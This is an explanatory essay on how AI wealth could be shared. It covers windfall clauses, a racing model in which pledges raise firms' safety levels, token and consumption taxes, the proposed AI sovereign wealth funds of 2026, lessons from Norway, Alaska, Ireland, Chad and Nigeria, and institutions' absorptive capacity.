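Under a windfall clause, an AI firm would agree, years before it had any extraordinary profits, to give a share of them to people whose work no company needs. SK Hynix's workers, by contrast, won a tenth of its operating profit because the company needed them. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause as a contract between the firm and one or more distributors, organisations that would spend the money for the public good anywhere in the world. Signing would be voluntary, but a distributor could sue a firm that had signed and didn't pay.

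### How much a firm would pay

A firm's payment depends on its yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A fixed dollar threshold would be simpler but could soon be out of date. If AI made the world economy ten times larger, a trillion-dollar profit might no longer be unusual.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest rates that work like income tax brackets, though they offer them only as an illustration. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. A firm with a profit of $3 trillion, or 2.5% of that, would pay as follows:

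| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Firm's profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,800 billion | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $3,000 billion | $370.8 billion |

The firm gives away 12.4% of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so a firm always keeps more by earning more. The 1% bracket is partly there so that distributors can learn to spend small sums before large ones arrive. A firm that had already paid for several years would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

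In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one firm, Saudi Aramco, profitable enough to reach the 1% bracket. They found no firm in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

Anthropic is far from paying anything under these rates. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. Even with no costs, four such quarters would produce a profit of $68 billion, a little over half the profit at which payments begin. To reach the 20% bracket with a profit margin of 20%, Anthropic would need revenue of $6 trillion a year, almost 90 times that $68 billion.

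That may be less remote than it sounds, because the company's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. Growth had slowed to 47% over the latest quarter, but even at that pace, revenue would reach $6 trillion in about three years. The company probably won't keep up that pace, since its sales would then equal 5% of today's world output.

### Why the promise is cheap to make early

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost of signing the clause for a firm that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If the firm earned that much and world output were $268 trillion, as forecast, it would owe $488 billion a year. They discount future payments by 10% a year, which makes all the payments together worth about $65 billion in 2019. Since the firm has only a 1% chance of owing anything, the expected cost is $649 million.

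They compare this with the $414 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year (all sums are in 2010 dollars). The comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because the $649 million covers every future payment and Gilead's giving covers a single year.

The cost rises steeply as success gets closer. If the same firm had a 50% chance of earning those profits starting in five years, the promise would cost it about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. A firm that waits until success is close therefore has a strong reason not to sign.

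The legal case also depends on signing early. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest American companies, including Anthropic. Directors there must act in the company's interest, but courts rarely question a gift to charity, since it may earn goodwill. The gift must also be reasonable, and judges use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on this point, the court allowed a gift that one side valued at 7% of the company's income and the other at 15% to 17%.

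At 12.4% of profit, the payment in the table would exceed the guide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should consider the promise's expected cost when the firm made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when the company had recently been worth $100 million. The options eventually brought in more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for such a small company, but their expected value in 2005 was reasonable.

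Shareholders might still sue years later to stop the payments. A judge would have to weigh the interests of the people expecting the money, and Delaware courts are very reluctant to cancel the contract rights of innocent third parties. This reasoning seems sound, though no court has ruled on a contract like this. The same reasoning gives little protection to directors who sign when a windfall is already close, because the expected cost is then enormous.

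### Ways to avoid paying

A firm could try to avoid paying by recording its profits in a related company that never signed the clause. The clause could prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of everything it owns. The firm couldn't legally pay the money out to shareholders first, because the clause would create a debt, and a company can pay dividends only from what is left after its debts. Selling the AI to an outsider wouldn't help either, since the sale price would count as profit.

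These answers work for things a firm owns, but researchers can leave and start a new company that hasn't signed the clause. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI to start their own company. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that other loopholes probably remain.

Reported profit can also be a poor measure of a firm's wealth. A firm that spends all its income on research and computing may report losses for years while its value rises sharply. Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion just after reporting a third-quarter loss, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That value is more than 1% of the world's annual output. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a clause could use market value instead, which managers can't easily lower without upsetting shareholders. A firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit,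 but it could pay in new shares.

A firm with a profit of $3 trillion might refuse to pay. It would have excellent lawyers, possibly better AI than the court, and enough money to bribe or threaten officials. The clause could require the firm to cover the distributors' legal fees and give them access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court. These terms would help the distributors fight the case, but wouldn't stop the firm from ignoring the verdict.

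Rivals that never sign may be a more immediate problem. They can offer investors all of their profits, so a firm that has signed might struggle to raise money and lose the race to one of them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving distributors non-voting shares and selling new investors a different class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. But stronger protection for investors may leave less for the public. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if this problem can't be solved, and they aren't confident that firms should adopt it at all.

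### Who would choose the causes

Whoever spends $371 billion a year decides which diseases to treat and which countries to help. O'Keefe and colleagues want the public to have a say, for example by electing some of the people in charge or being able to sue them for misusing the money. They would also let firms influence the spending so that more of them sign the clause. These aims conflict because a firm is most likely to sign if it can choose causes it already likes.

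An early offer to share a windfall came from Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium while the atomic bomb was in development. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. The people the money was supposed to help had no say, and a contract with a distributor that had to accept and publish every payment would have served them better.

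Governments could tax the windfall instead. Voters would have more control over the money, but most of it would probably stay in the country where the firm is based, whereas the clause could spread it around the world. Neither approach gives the public control of the AI itself, so a firm could make every payment and still have the kind of power that worries people who study coups.

### Why a dangerous race makes sharing attractive

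Firms might also sign because sharing the prize makes a race safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding a windfall clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. Each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins.

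A firm gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, while everyone gets 0 in a disaster. At *e* = 0, the firm doesn't mind a rival winning safely, and at *e* = 1, it considers that as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader's capability is greater than its rival's by Δ. To catch up, the rival would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, and this would also be its expected payoff. If it let the leader win, it would expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

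*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, the leader can't risk a safety level above 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

Now suppose that the winner must give away a share *τ* of the prize. Let *d* measure how much firms dislike this, from 0 if donating the money is as good as keeping it to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The winner's expected payoff becomes

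(1 − *τd*)*s*,

and the loser's becomes

[(1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τ*(1 − *d*)]*s*.

If *d* is less than *e*, losing is now less bad for a firm. The rival has less reason to skimp on safety, so the leader can choose more safety too. If the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the rival's from 0.20 to 0.47. Even the leader gains by giving half the prize away, because the prize is much more likely to survive.

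If both firms pledge the whole prize, winning is no better than losing, so both choose complete safety and each gets 1 − *d*. Firms that don't yet know who will be ahead should sign if this is more than they would expect from racing. The table, calculated from Bova and colleagues' formulas with *e* at 0.5, gives the highest *d* at which they would sign.

| Race | Chance of disaster without a clause | Highest *d* at which firms sign |
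|---|---|---|
| Five firms, moderate cost of safety | 45% | 0.67 |
| Two firms, high cost of safety | 42% | 0.56 |
| Two firms, moderate cost of safety | 23% | 0.42 |
| Two firms, low cost of safety | 5% | 0.29 |

Firms in a dangerous race expect to gain little from it, so they give up little by sharing. In the first two rows, they would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give the prize away.

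Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. This protects signatories from rivals that don't sign, but it also lets a single firm block the agreement. The benefits also depend on very large pledges. If the firms in the example pledged 12.4% of the prize, the share that the $3 trillion firm would pay, safety would rise only from 0.40 to about 0.45.

In the model, firms that learn each other's capabilities during the race usually still prefer the clause to having none, which is some evidence that they would stand by an early promise. But a leader can lose by the clause if it is so far ahead that it can already be completely or almost completely safe, because it would give up money for little or no gain. With half the prize pledged and *d* at 0.2, a leader whose safety was already 0.95 would see its expected payoff fall from 0.95 to 0.90. The model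 also assumes that the winner pays, so it can't show whether a firm would keep its promise after winning.

Good news about alignment could weaken firms' support for sharing just as a safe and very large windfall became more likely. Bova and colleagues don't draw this inference, but it follows from the table. A sudden breakthrough that made safety cheaper would move two firms from the third row towards the last. If their *d* was 0.35, they would have signed before the breakthrough but not after it. As safety gets cheaper still, the highest acceptable *d* falls towards 0.25.

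This inference comes from a model in which firms share profits only to make the race safer, but they may have other reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a clause to help firms recruit researchers who care about the public good, and to make governments less likely to seize or heavily tax the firms' profits. If a breakthrough led to wider use of AI and more people lost their jobs, the political pressure to share could grow even as the race became less dangerous.

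### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

The leading AI companies all say they intend to benefit humanity, as Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. OpenAI once had a rule that worked much like a windfall clause. Its first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the company.

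As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion under a 100-fold cap and could take out at most $1 trillion. If the company paid its owners $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap but $130 billion with a 26% stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap but only $2.6 trillion with the stake. The stake is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse in the extreme case that a windfall clause is meant for.

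The OpenAI Foundation's holdings, including rights to more shares, were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.025% of its holdings. An American private foundation has to distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be more than $8 billion on that sum. But the foundation still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. It would also have struggled to spend that much quickly, since its wealth was in a company that wasn't yet publicly traded. In 2026 it committed $1 billion to expand its giving, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

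Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, valued them at roughly $74 billion in late November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the plan also lets the board add 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a base level. This resembles a windfall clause based on market value, except that the board can choose not to add shares. Anthropic will hold the fund through a limited-liability company, which has no minimum spending rule and has to disclose less than a foundation. When Anthropic announced the plan, it hadn't said who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money.

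Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, a pledge worth $112 billion when the company went public. But the company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, also points out that the size of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. If the price halved, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion.

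At Anthropic's present profits, O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative clause would pay the public nothing, so the fund and the founders' pledges already offer more. The clause would do better in an extreme windfall, because the firm would have to give away a growing share of its profits even if its board or founders had changed their minds. The founders could at least make their own pledges legally binding. Founders Pledge, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent, already has technology entrepreneurs legally commit to giving part of the proceeds to charity when they sell their shares.

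## How public funds and taxes could capture and spend AI wealth

Pledges like those of Anthropic's founders let the givers decide how much to give and to whom. Governments can make sharing compulsory by taxing AI companies or taking stakes in them. They may need to, because AI could shrink one of their main sources of revenue, taxes on wages.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how much wage taxes could raise as workers' share of income falls. Let *s* be that share and *ε* a measure of how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. The most that wage taxes can raise, as a share of output, is

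*s*/(1 + *εs*).

With *ε* at 0.5, a tax on wages could raise at most 46% of output when workers get 60% of income, but only 25% when they get 29%. All American taxes now raise about 25% of output, so if workers' share fell below 29%, no tax on wages could pay for a government of today's size. Workers still get about half of the country's income, so this is a long way off.

Korinek and Lockwood's main replacement is a tax on consumption. Someone who lives off AI shares has no wages to tax but still pays the tax when they buy a car. A 25% consumption tax works like a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on the wealth people already have. Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

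Even this would fail if AI systems reinvested nearly everything they earned and their few owners spent little. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, and a high rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best rate is the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. In one of their examples, where people are less willing to shift consumption between years, it is 11%.

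### What each tax reaches

Taxing rents is less likely to do harm than taxing the normal return, which is the minimum return investors need to make an investment worthwhile. If a company earns a $40,000 rent on an AI that replaces an accountant and the government takes half, the company still gains by selling the AI's work. But if investors need an 8% return to build a data centre and a tax leaves them 6%, they won't build it.

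The two are hard to tell apart when investors take large risks. Suppose ten companies each put $1 billion into a new AI and only one succeeds, earning $12 billion. Together they have made $2 billion, but a tax collector who looks only at the winner sees a profit of $11 billion. A 50% tax on that profit would leave the ten with $6.5 billion of the $10 billion they put in, and nobody would invest. If the government also refunded half of each loser's loss, the ten would have $11 billion, a profit of $1 billion.

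Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, but it lets them deduct most investment immediately and refunds much of the tax value of their losses, and they keep drilling. An AI company facing a similar tax could move the rights to its models abroad, which an oil company can't do with an oil field.

| Instrument | What it reaches | What it misses or harms |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | Profit reported in the country | Profit that companies move abroad as licence fees |
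| Robot or computing tax | Machines in the country | The value of the AI model; discourages investment |
| Token tax | Customers' use of AI | Business use, if exempt |
| Levy on AI revenue | AI sales in the country | Also falls on companies that make a loss |
| Tax on rents | Profit above the normal return | Rents that look like rewards for risk |
| Public shareholding | Dividends and rising share prices | Companies the government has no shares in |

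Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose setting the token tax as a percentage of the customer's bill. A fixed charge per token would become a larger share of the price as prices fell. A charge of $1 per million tokens is 10% of a $10 price, but 2,000% if the price falls 200-fold to 5 cents. Irwin and colleagues also want cloud companies to check token counts, since AI companies could misreport them.

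Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt business use to avoid discouraging companies from adopting AI. But the tax would then miss an AI that does a bank's accounts, which is the kind most likely to replace taxed workers. An ordinary value-added tax also spares businesses, but it taxes the full price of what they sell to consumers. Extending it would probably do more than a separate token tax.

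A government might also tax AI for reasons other than revenue. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers taxes that each address a particular harm. Korinek and Lockwood note that a robot tax could steer inventors towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, at least while workers still matter to production. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) instead concludes that the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery. In its model, AI competes with office workers and so narrows the pay gap between them and manual workers, which reduces the government's need to redistribute income.

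### The rent that leaves the country

Most countries will buy their AI from abroad. Suppose a British company has sales of £100 million and costs of £80 million. At a corporate tax rate of 25%, it owes £5 million on its £20 million profit. If it also pays an American AI company a tax-deductible licence fee of £18 million, its profit falls to £2 million and its tax to £500,000. Taxing the British company's profit therefore doesn't capture the economic rent included in the fee.

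In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models this for a country that imports its AI. Foreign owners of AI models still collect a rent of about 13% of the country's output each year, long after competition has driven down the profit on robots and computers. Corporate tax raises almost nothing. The table shows the results for other taxes, including a withholding tax, which takes a share of the licence fee as it leaves the country.

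| Tax | Revenue, share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0% | 69% |
| Robot tax, 15% | 1.5% | 64% |
| Levy on AI revenue, 10% | 3.7% | 51% |
| Withholding tax, 30%, paid out to citizens | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

Foreigners end up owning so much because they use the rent to buy the country's companies. If they spent it all on the country's exports instead, they would own none of its capital, but the country would invest less and its output would be about 30% lower. Wossnig expects something in between.

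Wossnig assumed the size of the rent and that companies collect it through a deductible fee, so the failure of corporate tax partly follows from those assumptions. The ranking of the taxes stayed the same when Wossnig varied the rent widely. But AI companies don't yet earn such a rent, and competition may prevent it. The taxes could also greatly reduce output. In a version where AI companies respond to the levy and the withholding tax by offering less, output falls by about a fifth, which is several times what the taxes raise, though Wossnig calls the size of this effect illustrative. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which taxes reach the rent than about whether a country should impose them.

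When the owners of AI companies live in the country, the rent stays at home and makes them richer, and the country can apply a wealth tax to it. In the simulation, a 5% wealth tax reduces inequality to about the level of a country whose AI owners live abroad.

### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies. The shares would go into a public (or sovereign) wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments held for citizens' benefit. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the stake would be worth about $7 trillion. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list provided by Congress, would vote the shares.

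The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls this a one-time tax, but it would also apply to any new company once its yearly AI sales reached $200 million. A start-up whose sales rose from $199 million to $200 million would go from owing nothing to owing half the company. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a surprise tax on existing wealth can't discourage investments people have already made, though owners may call it expropriation and fear another such tax. But investors in future start-ups would expect this tax and pay less for their shares.

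The LPE Project supports a tax paid in newly issued shares and cites a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Large companies would also have to separate their AI business from the rest, so the public would get shares only in the AI business. Roll Call (2026) judged that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass the bill.

OpenAI had proposed its own version of such a fund in April, as one of several ideas for sharing prosperity in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give every citizen a stake and could invest in companies that use AI as well as those that make it. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide together where the money would come from, which Sanders's bill specifies.

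In a June essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments could pay for a universal basic income by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Anthropic's policy framework, as The Decoder describes it, ties each measure to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would open an investment account for every newborn and help people retrain. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance. It would consider a basic income or a public wealth fund only if unemployment rose above historic highs.

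A trigger agreed beforehand could save months of argument in a crisis, but unemployment is a poor trigger for a public wealth fund. Korinek and Lockwood list such funds among the preparations for advanced AI because shares work like insurance, paying off if AI takes over much of the economy. By the time unemployment had passed its historic high, investors would probably have bid up the price of AI shares, and the government would be buying too late to benefit from that rise. Unemployment figures also leave out people who have given up looking for work.

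The White House discussed a smaller stake, which companies would donate. Estimates ranged from 1% to 5%, and the administration would probably need Congress's approval, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was worth about $850 billion at the time, so a 5% stake would have been worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 4% of that each year would give each American about $5. President Trump hadn't said how the government would use its shares. According to a later report in Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary supported a public wealth fund, while the treasury secretary preferred children's investment accounts. The government already owned shares in other companies, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) values this equity strategy at $27 billion.

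In a June survey of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported Sanders's idea of making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026). Support was still 64% when the question named Sanders (InvestmentNews, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, 2026). Even then, 48% of Republicans were in favour, according to Verasight, the pollster.

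How the question is asked probably matters a great deal. Earlier that month, another poll, reported in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, let people pick any policies they wanted from a list. A tax on AI that would pay people a dividend came first, but only 39.9% chose it. People may approve of a policy when asked about it directly without wanting it enough to pick it from a list.

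### Owning the companies it regulates

A government with shares in AI companies would lose money whenever its own rules lowered the shares' value. If a new safety rule cut the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, the bill's 5% annual payout would fall from about $1,020 to $920 per American. Politicians would then have to defend the rule to millions of people who had each lost about $100 a year. After an alignment breakthrough, the public might join the companies in asking for safeguards to be removed.

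Companies may want this. Prospect suggests that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might consider a 5% stake a bargain if it protected the company from strict regulation or led the government to ban Chinese competitors. Taxes create the same problem, since a government that taxes profits at 21% also loses revenue when profits fall. But far more people would notice a smaller cheque than a fall in corporate tax revenue.

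Sanders wants control of the companies as well as their money. The commissioners would have to promote public safety and the welfare of workers, and at most four of the seven could come from one party, which is still a majority. Half the votes are usually enough to control a company when the other shareholders disagree. A president whose allies ran the commission would therefore have great influence over the country's most capable AI, and people who study coups fear that kind of influence. Non-voting shares would bring in the same money without the control. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both of Sanders's aims but prefers a different remedy from his.

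Other critics object to how the fund would get its shares. The Hoover Institution notes that Norway built its fund from oil revenue and Canada built its pension fund from contributions, whereas Sanders would take stock from private owners. Sanders replies that AI companies trained their models on the work of tens of millions of people. That is a reasonable argument for giving the public some claim, but not for setting the claim at half. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to drive companies abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if it was managed from the United States or kept most of the same shareholders, but it can't stop founders from starting their next company abroad.

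### How much a fund can spend

A $7 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would have $280 billion to spend annually, or about $820 for each of 342 million Americans. The bill's 5% rate would provide about $1,020 each, though the government could spend some of this on health care, education or housing instead. Korinek and Lockwood's point about insurance applies here too, since the payments would be modest today and would grow only if the companies did.

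A government that expects a windfall can limit its spending to the return on money it has already saved, or it can add its expected future income to those savings and spend the return on the total. Suppose a country has saved $1 trillion, expects future income worth another $4 trillion and earns 3% a year. It could spend $30 billion a year under the first, more cautious rule and $150 billion under the second.

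If the expected income then halves to $2 trillion, the second rule should have allowed only $90 billion. The government has been overspending by $60 billion a year and has to cut its spending by 40%. If it takes five years to notice, it has spent $300 billion too much, almost a third of its original savings. Under the cautious rule it doesn't have to cut anything.

But if the country saves cautiously and the $4 trillion does arrive, it will have denied help to people who lost their jobs early on, to save for people who will probably be richer. It could deal with this by spending more on temporary help, such as retraining, and waiting until the money is in the fund to make permanent promises, since AI profits are so hard to forecast that relying on them earlier would be reckless.

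Sanders's bill would spend a percentage of what the fund holds, but the price of an AI share depends mostly on profits investors expect the company to make in the future. Paying out 5% of the fund's market value is therefore closer to the second rule than it seems. Many AI companies pay no dividends, so the fund would also have to sell shares to raise the money. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear any losses, but if share prices halved, so would the payments. A fund could reduce this risk by gradually exchanging its AI shares for other shares, as OpenAI's more diversified version would allow.

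### Norway, Alaska and Ireland

Norway set up its fund by law in 1990, and it is now worth more than $2 trillion. The government pays its oil revenue into the fund and, under a guideline adopted in 2001, spends on average only the fund's expected return. It first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. It may spend more in a recession. At 3%, the fund provides over $60 billion a year for about 5.6 million people.

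Norway's fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, and may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any of them. Investing abroad keeps oil money from driving up the currency, the cause of Dutch disease. It also means that Norway seldom regulates the companies its fund owns, which avoids the main objection to Sanders's plan. That objection still applies to the oil company Equinor, because the state separately owns two-thirds of it.

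Alaska's fund dates from 1976 and holds about $91 billion. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of oil royalties to go into it. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings, but they can't spend the royalties deposited in it unless voters agree to change the constitution. Since 1982 Alaska has used part of the earnings to pay residents a yearly dividend, which gives voters a reason to protect the fund. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to use some of the earnings for the state budget.

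That protection weakened when oil revenue fell. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature could set its size each year. Alaska now limits withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value, but that money has to cover schools and roads as well as the dividend. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, down from more than $3,000 in 2022. New Mexico spends its fund's money on services instead of cheques. The $67 billion fund pays for more than a quarter of the state's school education, according to ImpactAlpha's *Give workers a stake in AI’s upside*.

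Ireland's experience is the closest to what AI might bring, because its windfall comes from a few multinational companies that book profits on patents and software there. Corporate tax revenue rose from less than €5 billion in 2014 to about €28 billion in 2024, not counting back taxes from Apple. Ten companies have been paying more than half of this revenue. In 2024 Ireland created a fund that is to receive 0.8% of the country's output each year until 2035 and can't pay anything out before 2041. A smaller fund will support infrastructure spending in a downturn.

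Ireland benefits from the same movement of profits that Wossnig expects to cost Britain money. The companies could move their patents again, or the United States could change its tax law, so Ireland is right not to count on the revenue lasting.

### When governments raid their funds

Ireland had tried this before, with a pension fund set up in 2001 that the government couldn't touch until 2025. When its banks collapsed, Ireland changed the law and used about €21 billion of the fund to rescue two of them. This may have been better than the alternatives available in 2009, but it shows that a parliament can remove the restrictions it places on a fund.

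Chad gave in much sooner. In 1999, to win the World Bank's support for an oil pipeline, it agreed to save a tenth of certain oil revenues for future generations and spend most of the rest on priorities such as health and education. Oil began to flow in 2003. By early 2006 the government had abolished the savings fund and added security to the priorities. The World Bank suspended its loans, but Chad had oil money by then and repaid the bank in 2008.

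Nigeria's oil savings account held more than $20 billion in November 2008 and less than $4 billion in June 2010. Some of the money was spent as intended, to make up for a crash in oil prices. But the account had no firm basis in law, and state governors kept demanding their share even after prices recovered.

A savings rule seems to last where somebody other than the government has a reason to defend it and the power to do so. Alaskans had both, because they wanted their dividend and could vote. In Chad, the main outside defender was a lender, and the government could end its influence by repaying its loan. An AI fund that pays every citizen would have many defenders, but they would want to protect this year's payment, and may not object to a larger one that uses up the savings.

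### Countries with no AI companies to tax

Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Irwin and colleagues add a few in other rich countries, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and note that the most advanced chips are also concentrated in a few places. Nearly every country in Africa and Latin America would have no large AI company to tax or take shares in.

Such countries can still tax the use of AI. Wossnig finds that moving computers abroad doesn't reduce what a levy on domestic sales collects, though companies could disguise where they earn the money. The amounts may be small. If a country of 50 million people spent $1 billion a year on foreign AI, a 10% levy would raise $100 million, or $2 a person. The United States may also retaliate. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

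Governments have tried to agree on how to share the right to tax such profits. A plan drawn up through the OECD would have let the countries where the largest multinationals' customers live tax a quarter of any profit above 10% of sales. If a company had sales of $100 billion and a profit of $40 billion, those countries could have taxed $7.5 billion of that profit. The plan needed American support, but President Trump renounced it in January 2025.

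A country can also buy shares in foreign AI companies once they are publicly traded. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians will profit from AI without having a leading AI company. A poor country would have to borrow to do the same, and would be left with the debt if share prices fell.

OpenAI's proposal focuses on the United States, although The Decoder quotes the company as saying that solutions "must ultimately be global". Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, even though people around the world wrote the books and websites the models learned from. If the same $350 billion a year were split equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $43.

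## Why institutions can fail to absorb sudden gains

A poor country that did receive $43 a person from AI would still have to turn the money into clinics and schools. Economists who study aid and public investment use the term "absorptive capacity" for how fast a country can do this well. A health ministry may have the money to build 200 clinics a year but only enough engineers to supervise 50. A laboratory, court or journal can have the same problem if it gets new results or tools faster than it can use them well.

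The economist Andrea Presbitero tested the idea in 2016 on World Bank projects in developing countries. Projects that began while a country was rapidly increasing its public investment were less likely to succeed, though the effect was fairly small. The cause is hard to establish. Officials may have had too many projects to supervise, which more staff would fix. Or the government may have built its most useful roads first, so later ones were worth less however well it managed them.

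Extra money can leave a country better off even if its projects succeed less often. Suppose a country goes from 100 projects a year to 200 and its success rate drops from 80% to 65%. It now completes 130 successful projects instead of 80. At the old success rate it would have completed 160, so the strain reduces the gain by 30. The country would be worse off than before only if fewer than 40% of its projects succeeded, or if the failures did damage of their own.

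### How a queue gets out of hand

Imagine an office that can handle 100 cases a month. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the standard model of a queue with a single server, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

1/(100 − *λ*) months,

where *λ* is the number of cases that arrive each month. At 90 cases, this is a tenth of a month, or about three days. At 99, it is a whole month, ten times as long, although the office has only 10% more work. The reason is that an office can't save up a quiet week. When it has few quiet weeks left, it has little chance to catch up after a busy one.

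At 180 cases a month the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 80 cases a month without limit. Even a six-month surge would leave 480 cases waiting. If arrivals then fell back to 90 a month, the office would reduce the backlog by only ten cases a month and need four years to clear it.

Hiring more staff makes a backlog worse at first, because experienced staff have to train the recruits. Suppose an office has ten officers who each handle ten cases a month, and it hires ten more when new cases rise to 180 a month. If each recruit takes up half of an experienced officer's time for three months, capacity falls to 50 cases a month and the backlog reaches 390 by the end of the training. The office can then handle 200 cases a month, but it still needs more than a year and a half to clear the backlog.

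Sorting cases by urgency is quicker to introduce. If 40 of the 180 cases are urgent and the office always takes those first, it can decide them within about a day on average. The other 140 share the remaining capacity, so the backlog still grows by 80 a month, but the people in it are those least harmed by waiting. Sorting works only if someone can tell which cases are urgent without doing most of the work on them.

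The office might also find that some of its work is unnecessary. If each case takes an officer two days, and one of those days is spent repeating another agency's check, dropping the repeated check immediately doubles capacity. But that check may still be useful, so before dropping it, the office should count the problems that only it catches, as with AI safeguards.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

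AI has already shifted the research bottleneck in many laboratories. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports how 637 American and British scientists use AI. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. But 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

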